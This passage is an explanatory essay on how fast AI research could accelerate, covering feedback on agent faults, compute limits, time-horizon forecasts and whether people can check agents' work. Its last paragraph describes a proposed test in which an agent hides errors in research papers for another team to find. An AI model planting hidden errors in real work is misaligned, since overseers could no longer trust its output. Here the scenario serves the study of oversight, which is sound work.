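Forecasts of a long and a short near-human period make different assumptions about feedback. Waymo's cars encountered closed freeway lanes too rarely for the company to quickly fix how they handled them. A company that gives its agents 2,000 tasks a day would encounter a once-in-10,000 fault about every five days. Developers can then collect examples and train on them, so this part of the long tail should shrink much faster than it did in driving. But they can't collect examples of faults that nobody notices. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast,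 points out that the tests behind METR's 1.9 figure mostly have clear goals and checkable results. The tests are good evidence of faster progress where feedback is good, but provide little evidence about progress elsewhere.

Limited computing power could slow research even if agents became perfectly reliable. By Amdahl's law, if waiting for experiments takes up half of a project, AI can at most double the speed unless it also chooses better experiments. Retrying a short program is easy, but retrying a large training run can occupy thousands of chips for another month. A long near-human period would be more likely if most important ideas needed tests on that scale. However, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so better use of the available chips probably contributed, though this doesn't show how far such gains can go.

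The trend in time horizons does not settle the question either, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If it takes an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, then getting there from about ten hours in November 2026 would take 7.6 doublings, or until early 2029 at 3.6 months each. To get there by the end of 2027, each doubling would have to take about a quarter less time than the one before. People disagree strongly about whether growth will accelerate that way, and the answer changes the forecast by more than a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up engineers' coding.

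The need for checking is the strongest reason to expect a delay, because OpenAI's agents still often needed human help in October 2026. But a fast transition can happen before agents overcome this weakness, as long as people or programs can recognise enough of the good results to build a better model, which may then have fewer weaknesses. This seems realistic for capability research, and Anthropic's speedup is already some evidence for it. For safety research, it depends on whether people can find the errors that agents leave behind.

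Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team missed many of them, faster AI research would mostly produce more safety findings that nobody could rely on.
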